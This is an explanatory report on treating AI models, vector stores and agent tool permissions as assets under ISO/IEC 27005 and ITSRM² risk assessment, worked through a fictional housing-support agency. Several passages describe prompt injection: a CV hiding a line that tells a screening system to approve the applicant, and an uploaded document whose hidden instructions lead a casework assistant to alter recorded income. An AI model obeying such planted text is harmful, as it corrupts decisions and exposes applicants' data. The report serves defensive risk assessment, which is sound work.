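# AI models, vector stores and tool permissions as assets in information security risk assessment

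## The AI components and the vocabulary of risk assessment

Information security risk assessment means finding out what could harm an organisation's information and services, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide what to do about it. Many organisations use an asset-based method, in which they list what they must protect and the components it depends on, then go through the threats to each component. ISO/IEC 27005, an international guidance standard, describes such an approach. ISO published the current fourth edition as *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). ITSRM², the European Commission's IT Security Risk Management Methodology, is an asset-based method aligned with that standard. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, compared such methods in *Interoperable EU Risk Management Framework* (2022) and singled out these two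 for their thorough account of the whole process.

An assessor who follows either of them keeps an asset register, a list of assets with their owners, values, locations and dependencies. In most organisations, the entries are familiar ones such as servers, databases and applications. Classification becomes harder when the organisation adds an AI assistant that takes in documents and acts on them, for instance to help with casework in a public agency. In *Interoperable EU Risk Management Toolbox*, Papadatos, Rantos and colleagues (2023) drew up a common classification of assets from ISO/IEC 27005 and ITSRM². Its headings for components are hardware, software, personnel, locations and utilities, and organisational infrastructure, which includes cloud and hosting services. An AI model could go under software or under services, and a permission to edit records has no obvious place. Papadatos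 and colleagues expected gaps of this sort and left the classification open to new categories.

### Assets, threats and scenarios

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a system with no AI in it, such as a payroll file on a database server.

The companion standard ISO/IEC 27002 (ISO, 2022) defines an asset as anything that has value to the organisation, and distinguishes two kinds. A *primary asset* is data or a function that the organisation needs, and whose loss is the harm under assessment. Examples are the payroll file, with its names, salaries and bank details, and the function of paying staff every month. A *supporting asset* is a component on which a primary asset depends, such as the server, the database software, the network or the payroll clerk. The server matters to the assessment because it holds the payroll file. Papadatos and colleagues describe supporting assets as the means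 by which someone can reach a primary asset, and measure an asset's value by the worst impact that a loss of security could have.

Loss of security means the loss of at least one of three properties.

- *Confidentiality*: no unauthorised reading. A colleague who looks up everyone's salary breaches it.
- *Integrity*: no unauthorised change. A fraudster who swaps one bank account number for another breaches it, and so does a clerk who overwrites the wrong column by mistake. The clerk has the right to edit the file, but nobody authorised that edit.
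- *Availability*: access when needed. If the server is down on payday, the file may be perfectly secret and perfectly correct and the staff still go unpaid.

A *threat* is a possible cause of harm to an asset, deliberate or accidental. Papadatos and colleagues sort threats into natural events, industrial failures, human error, deliberate attacks and problems with third-party services. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat take effect. For the payroll file, an outsider who wants bank details is a threat, and an administrator's password that is reused on three other systems is a vulnerability.

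A *risk scenario* states which threat harms which property of which primary asset, through which supporting asset. For example, an outsider with a stolen administrator password (threat) copies the payroll file (primary asset) from the database server (supporting asset), breaching the file's confidentiality (property). ISO/IEC 27005 defines a risk scenario more loosely, as a sequence or combination of events that leads from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. ITSRM² is more structured. As ENISA describes it, the analyst takes each combination of primary asset, security property and supporting asset and looks for the threats most likely to occur there. One file on one server can therefore produce many scenarios, including the stolen password and a disk failure on payday.

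The assessor gives each scenario a level of risk, which combines how likely it is with how serious its consequences would be. A security measure, such as a second login step for administrators, changes that level, and the *residual risk* is what remains once the assessor has taken the measures into account. ISO warns that a measure may not have the effect its owner assumes, and that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. Both warnings deserve extra attention when the component is new to the assessor.

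### One request through an AI system

Suppose the same organisation sets up an assistant for questions about pay. An employee types, "I've moved house. Does my travel allowance change, and can you update my address?" To handle this request, the assistant needs the staff handbook, a model and access to the payroll system.

A *model* is a trained system that produces outputs from inputs, and its *weights* are the numbers learned in training. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains that a model's developers shape its rules only indirectly, through the data and the training process. An assessor therefore can't find the rule on, say, travel allowances by reading the weights.

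Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the handbook into passages, which engineers call chunks. A passage may be a few paragraphs long or much shorter. *ragR* (2026), which documents a package for the programming language R, describes a setting that makes each sentence a separate passage. An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answer, then converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together. The embeddings go into a *vector store*, a database that software searches by similarity. In *ragR*, the store holds each passage's text next to its embedding, with identifiers and metadata. So a vector store usually contains a second, readable copy of the documents, or of large parts of them.

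When the employee's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too. It has to be the same model, because two embedding models place texts in different spaces and distances between those spaces mean nothing. (An organisation that changes its embedding model must therefore convert every stored passage again.) The store then compares the question's embedding $q$ with each passage's embedding $d$, commonly by cosine similarity:

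$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the embedding of the question is $(0.6, 0.8)$, that of the passage on travel allowances is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and that of the passage on parking permits is $(1, 0)$. All three have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. This is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$ for travel allowances and $0.6$ for parking permits, so the store returns the travel passage first. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) points out that this choice depends only on the vectors. The wording of a passage affects it only through the embedding, although some systems add another model that compares the question with the text of the best candidates and re-orders them.

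The application around the model now assembles the *prompt*, which is the full text the model receives. It contains the developers' standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages. *Retrieval-augmented generation* means fetching passages from a store and adding them to the input before the model answers. The model produces its reply from the prompt piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next.

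The change of address requires an action, so the organisation has made the assistant an *agent*, a model connected to software that lets it take actions in several steps. The model produces structured text that names a tool, here "update address", and the values to use. A tool is a program that carries out one kind of action. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the tool to change the payroll system and adds the result to the model's input. The model may then name another tool or write its final reply. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count both tool results and descriptions of the available tools among the inputs of an AI system.

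A *tool permission* lets an agent perform a given action on a given resource through a tool. An employee who makes a request sees the same confirmation whether the permission covers one field in their own record or every field of every record. The broader permission can result when whoever connected the tool gave it an existing account with full write access.

### What each component stores, and who controls it

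Most of these components keep something after the request is over.

| Component | What it stores | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Original files and their access rights | The department that owns them |
| Embedding model | Weights | Supplier, or the organisation if it holds the weights |
| Vector store | Passage text, embeddings, identifiers, metadata | The organisation or its cloud supplier |
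| Application around the model | Standing instructions, conversation history, logs | The team that runs the assistant |
| Language model | Weights; a supplier may also keep prompts and replies | Supplier, or the organisation if it holds the weights |
| Tool | Program code and login credentials | The team that connected it |
| Tool permission | A grant in the agent's settings or in the payroll system's access rules | Administrators of the agent or of the payroll system |

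The two rows with weights in them depend on whether the organisation uses a hosted model or runs the model itself, a choice it makes early on. A *hosted model* is one that a supplier runs and the organisation reaches over a network, so the organisation never holds the weights. Every prompt goes to the supplier, including any passages and payroll details the application has put in it. The contract governs how long the supplier keeps that text and whether it gives notice before changing the model version. If the organisation instead obtains the weights and runs the model on machines it controls, prompts can stay inside the organisation and the version changes only when the organisation changes it. However, the organisation then has to protect a large file from tampering and keep costly hardware running.

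Many systems mix the two. The example call in *ragR* specifies an embedding model that OpenAI runs as a service, so an organisation could keep its vector store in its own building and still send the text of every passage to OpenAI for embedding.

An organization can also hold a model's weights without knowing where they came from. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that training a model from scratch is so expensive that developers often build on other people's models and datasets, with little or no view of how these were made. Embeddings can come from elsewhere too. *Signed but Steerable* reports that a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. Suppliers of document packs for such devices therefore commonly include ready-made embeddings, which the device must either use unchecked or have some way to verify.

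The table leaves out a second kind of control, influence over content. The IT department may run the vector store, but anyone who can get a document into the handbook folder determines part of what the model will receive. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the path of such content in six stages, from the outside sources to the delivered answer. It treats this path as the central security problem of retrieval-augmented systems because an attacker can use it to steer the answer without touching the model or the user's question.

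*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve them for interview.

In the CV example the damage is one undeserved interview. If the system could also send email or edit personnel records, the same trick would be far more useful to an attacker. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MATRA*, a framework for assessing the risks of agents, that the impact of such an attack ultimately depends on what the agent's tools and permissions allow. The framework still starts conventionally, with a named asset, one of the three security properties and a concrete harm, such as the theft of customers'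 personal data from a production database. This is some evidence that the payroll vocabulary carries over to agents, at least for describing what can go wrong.

It leaves the assessor of the pay assistant with three questions:

- How should the register represent these components? The vector store could be one entry, or the text and the embeddings could have separate ones, and a permission might be an asset in its own right or a property of the tool.
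- Which threats apply to each of them, given that general threat catalogues list fires, disk failures and stolen passwords but may have no entry for a hidden line in a CV?
- Where does the comparison with servers, databases and software fail? A database engine can keep the instructions in a query apart from the data, and David C argues that current language models have no equivalent boundary.

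## How ISO/IEC 27005 and ITSRM² get from assets to risks

To turn an asset register into a ranked list of risks, an assessor has to decide which threats to consider for each asset, how to rate them and how to combine the ratings. ISO/IEC 27005 describes the steps but lets the organisation choose the rating scales and calculations. ITSRM² supplies both, along with catalogues of threats and security measures. This makes ITSRM² easier to apply to an ordinary database, but harder to adapt to a component missing from its catalogues.

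### The ISO/IEC 27005 process

ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on meeting the risk requirements in ISO/IEC 27001, the standard against which auditors certify organisations. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation manages its security. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 aligned the guidance with the new ISO/IEC 27001 of the same year, introduced the concept of a risk scenario and merged several annexes into one. It was adopted as a European standard in August 2024 (iTeh Standards, *EN ISO/IEC 27005:2024*, 2024). ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the next regular review is due by 2027.

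The process starts with *context establishment*. The organisation settles the scope of the assessment and its *risk criteria*, the terms against which it will judge how serious a risk is. These include a threshold for accepting risks. Risk assessment follows in three steps:

- In *risk identification*, the assessor finds and describes the risks and names a *risk owner* for each, someone with both the authority to manage the risk and the accountability for it.
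- In *risk analysis*, the assessor estimates the consequences and the likelihood and combines them into a level.
- In *risk evaluation*, the assessor compares the levels with the criteria and sets priorities.

The right risk owner for an AI assistant may be someone outside the IT department. If the main risk is that the assistant edits records it shouldn't, the owner should be someone with the authority to withdraw its permission to edit records.

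The last main step is *risk treatment*. The organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity behind it, remove its source, reduce its likelihood or consequences, share it with an insurer or another party, or knowingly keep it. After choosing its measures, the organisation compares them with the reference list in ISO/IEC 27001 and records the outcome in a *Statement of Applicability*. The risk owners then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. ISO notes that treatment can create new risks. For example, an agency that logs every prompt to detect misuse creates another store of personal data.

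ISO/IEC 27005 advises repeating the assessment, perhaps with a different scope or additional expertise, if it hasn't produced enough information to choose measures or if the residual risk is still too high after treatment. This helps with unfamiliar components, because an assessor can first enter the whole AI assistant as one supporting asset and split it up in a later round where the risks look serious enough to justify the work.

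ISO/IEC 27005 does not prescribe a formula for calculating risk. Lambrinoudakis, Gritzalis and colleagues (2022), in *Compendium of Risk Management Frameworks with Potential Interoperability*, found that the 2018 edition offered example scales and matrices but no single method. The 2022 edition has a clause on choosing an appropriate method, and its example techniques are in an annex marked as informative, so they are optional. Two agencies can therefore both follow the standard, assess the same assistant and arrive at risk levels that mean different things.

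### Starting from assets or from events

The 2022 edition also contrasts asset-based and event-based approaches to identifying risks. A fictional public agency that decides housing support applications can illustrate both. Its caseworkers use an assistant that searches guidance and earlier case files, drafts decisions and can update fields in a case file.

In the asset-based approach, the assessor works upwards from components such as the vector store, identifying which threats apply to each one and which data or functions those threats could harm. For example, a caseworker could use the vector store to retrieve passages from a case file they have no right to open.

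In the event-based approach, the assessor works down from an unwanted outcome and whoever might want to cause it. The agency's managers worry about paying support to people who aren't entitled to it. A dishonest applicant could attach a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant might retrieve that document while a caseworker prepares the decision, and then change the income recorded in the file. This scenario involves the upload page, the vector store, the model and the assistant's access to case files, and it could happen even if each of them worked as its administrators intended.

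The asset-based approach produces detailed scenarios that each name a component, so the agency knows where a security measure would go. The register also makes it fairly easy to see which components nobody has looked at yet. But with 4 primary assets, 3 security properties and 12 supporting assets, the assessor has $4 \times 3 \times 12 = 144$ combinations to work through before considering any threats. The approach also can't find threats to a component that is missing from the register.

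The event-based approach produces a few scenarios that managers recognise, and it handles chains of components well. However, it depends on how well the participants can imagine an adversary. They may overlook mundane failures, such as an indexing job that stops halfway because a disk is full, and their scenarios often aren't specific enough for an administrator to know which setting to change.

An assessor can combine the two. Papadatos and colleagues do this in a worked example about ransomware at an electricity distribution company, where the unwanted event is the encryption of the database behind the company's network operations. They lay out eight steps that lead up to it, in which the malware arrives through an update to the backup software and the attackers take over an administrator's account, explore the network and delete the backups before encrypting the data. For each step, Papadatos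 and colleagues identify the assets involved, a threat from a catalogue and the security properties affected. Exploring the network affects only confidentiality, for example, and deleting the backups affects only availability.

The same layout would suit the applicant's document, which also passes through several components, none alarming when assessed alone. But I would be careful about treating either approach as proven.

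ENISA's review of these methods scored how easily they can exchange components, and that score doesn't show which approach finds more of the risks that later occur.

### The seven processes of ITSRM²

The European Commission's digital department maintains ITSRM², which is one of the security standards for the Commission's own information systems. Netcompany-Intrasoft, a contractor that carries out risk assessments for EU institutions, dates the first version to March 2018 and reports that analysts can use either a spreadsheet from the department or an online tool called GovSec. The Commission's decision on IT security rules also covers systems that outside parties run for it under contract, and the terms of those contracts must comply with the rules. A model that a supplier hosts for the Commission would therefore seem to be covered.

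ENISA describes version 2.0, from 2020, as a sequence of seven processes.

| Process | Main inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System security characterisation | Information about the system and its context | System description, security contacts, constraints, mandatory measures |
| 2. Primary assets | Impact scales, catalogue of adversaries, scale of adversaries' interest | Inventory of data and functions, with their value and attractiveness |
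| 3. Supporting assets | Design documents, catalogue of supporting assets | Register of components |
| 4. System modelling | Both asset lists, data flows, architecture | Map of which components handle which data and functions |
| 5. Risk identification | The map, threat catalogue, weaknesses of the components | List of risk scenarios |
| 6. Risk analysis and evaluation | Primary assets, scenarios, threat catalogue, risk scale, any measures and treatments from earlier rounds | Risk register, ordered from highest to lowest |
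| 7. Risk treatment | Results of the earlier processes, catalogue of measures | Treatment register |

Process 1 corresponds to context establishment in ISO/IEC 27005. Its output includes mandatory measures because some requirements apply regardless of the later scores. For instance, if the housing agency must keep personal data within the EU, that already rules out some hosted models.

In process 2, the analyst lists the data and functions and gives each a value. Since version 2.0, the analyst also flags personal data and considers the impact on the people concerned as well as on the organisation. The agency would therefore assess how the disclosure of a case file would affect the agency and, separately, the applicant. If nobody knows in advance what data a system will process, as with an assistant that accepts any document a caseworker uploads, the analyst can base the value on a hypothesis.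 The analyst also rates how attractive each primary asset is to potential adversaries, based on the adversaries' power and their interest in the asset.

Processes 3 and 4 deal with the components and their connections. Process 4 produces a system model, which here means a representation of the architecture, not an AI model. Process 5 uses it to determine which threats could reach which data.

Process 5 builds each scenario on a *triplet* of one primary asset, one security property and one supporting asset. For the housing agency, three triplets might be:

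- case files, confidentiality, vector store
- case files, integrity, case management software
- deciding applications, availability, hosted model

For the first triplet, a possible threat is the caseworker who retrieves passages from a closed file. For the second, it might be an unauthorised change to an applicant's income, and for the third, an outage at the supplier. The triplet prevents two common mistakes: recording a weakness in the vector store without stating whose data it endangers, and recording "loss of case files" without naming a component through which it could happen. But a triplet holds only one supporting asset. The applicant's document passes through several, so the analyst has to either record several scenarios or pick one component and describe the rest of the route in words.

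In process 6, the analyst first calculates the *inherent risk*, the level before any security measures, and then the residual risk after existing and planned ones. The options in process 7 are to mitigate, avoid, share or accept the risk. The next assessment uses the registers from process 7 as input to process 6.

ITSRM² takes its measures from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commission sorts them into mitigating, supporting and corporate measures. ENISA's review cites revision 4, which NIST replaced in 2020 with revision 5. The newer revision added a group of controls for supply-chain risk, which are relevant to an organisation that obtains a model or ready-made embeddings from someone else. According to ENISA, analysts can import further measures into ITSRM².

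### How ITSRM² scores a scenario

The core of the scoring is one multiplication:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{consequence}$$

The consequence depends on the primary asset's value, on a scale from 1 to 10. Papadatos and colleagues report that this value is based on ten parameters, including financial loss.

The analyst assesses the threat level differently for accidental and deliberate threats. For accidental threats, the analyst estimates the *frequency* as every day, every month, once a year, once in 10 years or once in a century. For deliberate threats, the analyst mainly considers *power*, which covers the adversary's knowledge, capabilities and resources, and *easiness*, a rating of the effort the attack would take. ENISA lists these factors but not the rule for combining them.

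The resulting risk ranges from 1 to 50, in five bands. Since the value goes up to 10, the maximum risk of 50 implies that the threat level goes up to 5. A threat level of 3 and a value of 8 would therefore give a risk of 24. Analysts can customise the risk matrix, but the formula stays the same.

These numbers are useful for ranking risks and little else. If a threat expected once a century is scored 1 and one expected every day is scored 5, the threat level rises fivefold while the frequency rises about 36,500-fold. A risk score of 40 therefore doesn't mean twice the expected loss of a score of 20. Scores also can't be compared directly with those from other methods. ENISA gives the example of an auditor who has to compare a risk level of 18 in ITSRM² with a level of 4 in TVRA, a method from the European telecoms standards body ETSI.

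Frequency is also hard to rate for AI components. An organisation can use years of records to estimate how often disks fail, but a new assistant has no such history. Its first frequency ratings will be largely guesswork, and the risk register should show which ratings are guesses.

The analyst calculates residual risk from inherent risk using *mitigation factors*. Papadatos and colleagues define a mitigation factor as the percentage by which a measure reduces the likelihood, the consequence or both. According to ENISA, this part of the method allows no flexibility in the calculation. An analyst who doubts that a prompt injection filter works would have to express that doubt by choosing a lower percentage.

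### Fixed asset types and missing vulnerabilities

According to ENISA's review, analysts can modify ITSRM²'s catalogue of supporting assets but can't add new types to it. An assessor therefore has to fit a model, a vector store or a tool permission into an existing type, and chooses which one when compiling the asset register.

The restriction matters because, in catalogues of this kind, an asset's type determines which threats the analyst sees. ITSRM² takes its threats from MAGERIT, a risk management method of the Spanish public administration, and its software tool PILAR. MAGERIT has the same threat groups as the toolbox by Papadatos and colleagues, except the one for third-party services. For each of its 70 entries, the toolbox indicates which properties the threat can harm, whether it is deliberate, accidental or environmental, and which types of supporting asset it affects. A natural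 fire, for example, harms the availability of hardware and premises.

The toolbox lists social engineering, the manipulation of people into serving someone else's interests, as a threat only to personnel. An analyst who enters the casework assistant as software and checks only the threats listed for software will miss it. Yet the hidden instructions in an applicant's document resemble social engineering at least as much as they resemble software tampering, because the attacker leaves the program intact and gives it misleading text. A cautious analyst would also check the threats listed for personnel and services.

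ENISA found that ITSRM² accepts new threats and whole new threat catalogues, which gives the agency a partial workaround. It can't add "model" as a type, but it can add prompt injection as a threat, provided that it attaches the threat to every existing type under which it has entered an AI component.

Vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that a threat could exploit, don't enter the score. Analysts look for them in process 5, but the formula in process 6 has no term for them. Similarly, MAGERIT used vulnerabilities only in its first version. For deliberate threats, the easiness rating can account for much of a vulnerability's effect, since attacking a weak component takes less effort. For accidental threats, the analyst can account for a vulnerability only by adjusting the frequency.

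This makes some improvements hard to track. If the agency starts stripping hidden text from uploaded documents, the analyst could rate the attack as harder, which lowers the threat level, or enter the filter as a security measure with a mitigation factor. Doing both would count the filter twice. A written rule for such cases is worth having before several analysts work on the same assistant, because they could otherwise score identical systems differently.

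Both findings concern the methodology as described in ENISA's December 2022 review, and the Commission may have changed it since. The European Commission (2026) gives 6 March 2026 as the publication date of its current security standards, but its summary does not mention a version of ITSRM² or any changes to it. An agency that uses the methodology should therefore check whether the list of asset types in its own copy is still closed and whether the risk formula still has only two factors.

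### MONARC and EBIOS Risk Manager

Two other European methods handle these points differently. MONARC, which Luxembourg's cybersecurity agency created in 2013, is also asset-based, but it gives vulnerability a factor of its own:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{impact}$$

If the agency used MONARC, the filter for hidden text would lower the vulnerability rating and leave the other two factors unchanged. A reader of the risk register could then see that the assistant has become harder to mislead, although applicants have as much reason to cheat as before and a successful attempt would do as much damage. To show this, the analyst has to rate the vulnerability separately, which is difficult for a model whose behaviour nobody can predict from its weights.

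MONARC is also more open to new components. ENISA reports that analysts can modify and expand its asset categories, threats and vulnerabilities. MONARC's *Method Guide* recommends starting with the essentials and breaking primary assets down into supporting assets in order of priority, with more technical detail in later rounds. MONARC's risk labels need care when compared with those of other tools, because the scales can differ. For a denial-of-service threat with the highest ratings for both impact and probability, Papadatos and colleagues got "high" from MONARC and "very high" from their own toolbox. Both results are the top level of their scales, since MONARC has three risk levels and the toolbox has five.

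EBIOS Risk Manager, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, combines assets with scenarios. Analysts list business assets and the supporting assets behind them, much as in ITSRM², and rank *feared events* on a severity scale from G1 to G4. They then develop strategic scenarios, which describe who would attack, what they want and which outside parties they might go through, and operational scenarios, which set out the technical steps. ENISA notes that EBIOS has no catalogue of vulnerabilities. Analysts identify them by checking the system against a baseline of good practice and regulation, which is a weakness for AI components where the baseline predates them.

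The advantage of EBIOS for the housing agency is that analysts would consider the dishonest applicant early, as a source of risk with a motive and a legitimate way to submit documents. An agency that has to use ITSRM² could borrow this step. Its analysts could work out a few attack routes with caseworkers before process 5, then break each route into triplets and score those in the usual way.

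## Deciding what to enter in the asset register

Before the housing agency can build triplets or score anything, it has to decide which parts of its assistant to enter in the register. This takes more thought than it would for a payroll server, because the agency rents one part from a supplier, another part is largely a copy of data it already protects elsewhere, and the permission to change a case file isn't a component in the usual sense.

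### The casework assistant

All figures about the fictional housing agency and its assistant are illustrative. Applicants upload payslips, tenancy agreements and letters through a web page, and the originals go into the case management software. Every night, an indexing job splits the new documents into passages and adds them to a vector store, which now holds 200,000 passages from about 10,000 case files. A small separate collection in the same database holds passages from the agency's published guidance. The agency runs the embedding model on its own servers, using downloaded weights, and an outside supplier hosts the language model.

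The assistant uses its own account to access other systems, whichever caseworker is asking. This agent account has four tools, which let it search the store, read a case, update a case and send email. The email tool can send to any address because caseworkers write to landlords, employers and other agencies, and nobody wanted to maintain a list of permitted addresses.

The agency has four primary assets at stake: the case files, the guidance, the function of deciding applications, and the function of corresponding with applicants and third parties.

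### Primary or supporting

Registers separate primary and supporting assets because they contribute differently to the risk score. Ponsard (2024), in *Building a Cybersecurity Risk Metamodel for Improved Method and Tool Integration*, compared the concepts behind several risk methods and tools and combined them into one model. The model links impact to business assets, which correspond to primary assets here. It links feasibility to supporting assets, because attackers exploit weaknesses in them. An assessor who misclassifies a component may give it a value it doesn't have or never look for its weaknesses.

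In most cases, an organisation can classify a component by asking whether it would lose something it needs if someone copied, altered or blocked the component without harming any data or function already on the list of primary assets. If so, the component is a primary asset or contains one. If not, it is a supporting asset.

A hosted language model is normally a supporting asset. If someone stole the weights, the theft would harm the supplier rather than the agency. If the model went down, caseworkers would decide applications more slowly, but the harm would be to a function already on the list.

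A company that trains a model and sells access to it should enter the weights as primary data, and the servers that store and run them as supporting assets. A competitor with a copy of the weights could undercut the company even if every customer record and service stayed intact.

Weights that an organisation trains on its own records and uses only internally fall in between. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that a model partly memorises its training data, so an outsider can infer some of it from the model's behaviour. If the agency had trained a model on case files, a leak of the weights could expose applicants. But the harm would still be to the case files, so the weights would be a supporting asset that holds a partial copy of primary data.

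The same reasoning applies to the vector store, where the copy is much easier to read. The register should record that the store holds this copy, since an administrator who sees only "search index" may not realise that it contains people's incomes. But the assessor shouldn't value the passages a second time, because one leak would then count twice.

This changes if the store holds something that exists nowhere else. If the agency deleted the originals after indexing them, the passages would become the case files. If caseworkers explained their reasons for a decision only in conversations with the assistant, those conversations would be part of the record and belong with the primary data.

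### Which existing type to use

ITSRM² accepts no new asset types, so an agency that uses it has to assign each AI component to an existing type. The toolbox by Papadatos and colleagues, whose asset types derive partly from ITSRM², is a reasonable substitute for it when working out the consequences of those assignments.

| Component and fit | What the fit brings | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model as software | Software vulnerabilities, tampering, missed updates | All threats from suppliers and cloud services |
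| Model as external service | Lock-in, change of jurisdiction, secondary use of data | Tampering with software, missed updates |
| Vector store as database, under software | Unauthorised access, alteration and disclosure of information | Failure to delete data, failure to keep customers' data apart |
| Permission as credential | Impersonation, unauthorised access | Harm done through the valid account, with nothing stolen |
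| Permission as configuration | Wrong settings, manipulated settings | Settings that are as intended but too broad |

The choice of asset type matters most for the model. The toolbox lists 12 threats from cloud and third-party services, all of which apply only to the type that includes ICT services. Tampering with software and missed updates apply only to software. An organisation that rents its model should therefore enter it as a service, and one that runs the weights itself should enter it as software. Neither type includes social engineering, which the toolbox applies only to personnel.

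"Database" fits the vector store for most purposes, but not for deletion. If the agency erases a closed case from the case management software, passages from it may remain in the store. The toolbox lists the threat "insecure or ineffective deletion of data" only for services, so an analyst who goes through the software threats would not be reminded to ask about leftover passages.

Of the three, tool permissions are the hardest to fit into an existing asset category. Papadatos and colleagues mention access privileges when they describe configuration errors and as something that users can abuse, but never as an asset. An analyst who enters a permission as a credential will look for stolen passwords. Nobody steals one in the scenario with the dishonest applicant, because the agent uses its own account to do something its administrators allowed. Entering the permission as configuration would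 lead the analyst to look for settings that differ from what the administrators wanted, but they set up the email tool so that it could write to anyone.

Adding a second type field to the register is an easy remedy. The analyst enters the model once, as a service, and lists software and personnel as further types whose threats should be checked. Three separate entries would cover the same threats but duplicate some of them, such as configuration errors, which apply to both software and services. The agency should also write down its mapping so that the next analyst starts from the same threats.

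### Four ways to record a permission

Practice on permissions isn't settled, and two published asset lists for AI systems don't register them separately. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, distinguish eight types of AI asset:

- inputs
- outputs
- details or explanations of outputs
- datasets
- model parameters, which include the weights
- hyperparameters, meaning the settings for a model's design, data processing and training
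- criteria for validation or monitoring
- results of validation or monitoring

A tool's description counts as an input and the model's request to use the tool counts as an output, but the right to carry out that request appears nowhere.

Van hamme and colleagues applied MATRA to a developer who uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to help run an online booking platform. They listed seven assets: API credentials (keys that let one program use another), messaging accounts, workspace files, conversation history and memory, the agent application, the production database, and the platform's end users. The list does not include the model or any permissions.

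These omissions are weak evidence against registering permissions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mainly ask how an attacker could steal or manipulate the AI itself, whereas a permission matters because of what it lets the AI do to everything else. In the MATRA case, permissions are covered under other headings. The end users are an asset because the agent can message them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controls the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords. The deployment description includes the available tools, and limits such as a read-only database role count as controls.

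An assessor who wants to be more explicit could enter each permission as a *separate asset*. Each permission then has an owner and an expiry date, and a triplet can include it as the route by which harm occurs. For example, "case files, integrity, permission to update a case" identifies exactly what the agency could withdraw. Separate entries make the analysis longer, though. With four primary assets and three security properties, each additional supporting asset adds 12 combinations to check, so four permissions add 48. Some of those combinations make little sense, such as one that pairs the permission to update a case with the confidentiality of the guidance, which the agency publishes anyway.

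Treating permissions as an *attribute of the agent's account* is more compact. The register has one entry for the account, with a field that lists what the account may do. This suits administrators, who usually manage rights by account, and it puts dangerous combinations side by side. Someone who sees "read every case" next to "send email to anyone" can see how a case file might leave the agency. However, all the permissions share one owner, and a triplet that names the account doesn't identify which permission was at fault.

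The assessor can also record a permission as a *link between agent and resource*, by drawing a line from the agent account to the case management software and labeling it "update, all cases, all fields". This is arguably the most accurate representation, and it fits the system model from process 4 of ITSRM². But many registers are spreadsheets, in which a link has no row and so no owner or expiry date. The email permission also has no resource that the agency could register at the other end of the link, since the tool can reach any address in the world.

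A permission fits the toolbox's definition of access control, a means of ensuring that access to assets "is authorised and restricted", but recording it as a *control* suits only the restriction, not the permission itself. A rule that the assistant may email only addresses in the case file lowers the risk, so it belongs among the security measures. The permission to send email raises the risk, because without it the assistant couldn't send anything. An analyst who enters both as one control may count a risk the agency created as a protection.

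Most permissions can be recorded as attributes of the account. A permission warrants a separate entry when it lets the agent change something or send something out, and the agency could withdraw it while the rest of the assistant kept working. Someone then has a decision to make about that permission alone, and the register should name that person. Permissions to update a case or send email both qualify. Permissions to search and read stay with the account because the assistant would be useless without them. Whether or not a permission has its own entry, the assessor should draw its links in the system model and list any restrictions on it as controls.

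### How finely to split the rest

Similar questions come up for the smaller parts of the system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions), conversation history, retrieved passages and tool descriptions as components of a single asset type, inputs, and embeddings as a component of datasets. They accept that each component is also an asset, but base their analysis on the types so that it applies to other systems. The agency is assessing only one system, so it can list components separately wherever doing so would change what it does. It usually would if different people can alter the components, or if the components need different protection.

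The *system prompt* gets its own entry because the agency's casework team can edit it on a settings page without code review. If it changed only with a new software release, it could stay within the application's entry.

*Tool descriptions* explain to the model what each tool does and how to call it. The agency wrote all four and keeps them on the same settings page, so they can share an entry with the system prompt. A third-party tool's description would need a separate entry with the third party as its supplier, because the description goes into the model's input and whoever writes it can add text there. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give this as an example of prompt injection by an attacker who can't read the user's question.

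The embedding model needs its own entry because it comes from a different source than the language model and changes at different times. Replacing it would also require converting all 200,000 passages again.

*Agent memory* is whatever the system keeps from one conversation for use in later ones. Van hamme and colleagues put it in one entry with the conversation history and rated only the harm from a loss of integrity, treating confidentiality as not applicable in that deployment. The agency can't leave out confidentiality, because its conversation history contains applicants' names and incomes. So far, the assistant keeps this history only for display and audit. If it later gains a long-term memory that it writes itself and consults in every conversation, that memory should have its own entry, since one false note could then affect unrelated cases.

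The agency also keeps the results of its own tests of the assistant. These are easy to leave out of the register because they aren't part of the running system, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warn that such results can show an attacker where a model fails. The agency adds them to the entry for history and logs, which already has restricted access.

### What to record about each component

Every entry needs a name, an owner, a location and its dependencies. Papadatos and colleagues note that an asset's owner is responsible for its use and security but doesn't necessarily have property rights to it. So the hosted model needs an owner inside the agency, even though the supplier holds the weights. The further fields depend on the component:

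- *Models*: supplier, version and date of the last change, a hash of the weights, what the supplier discloses about the training data, how long it keeps prompts, and when the contract ends. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
- *Vector store*: source data and its sensitivity, embedding model and version, date of the last indexing run, and how the agency removes passages when it deletes a case.
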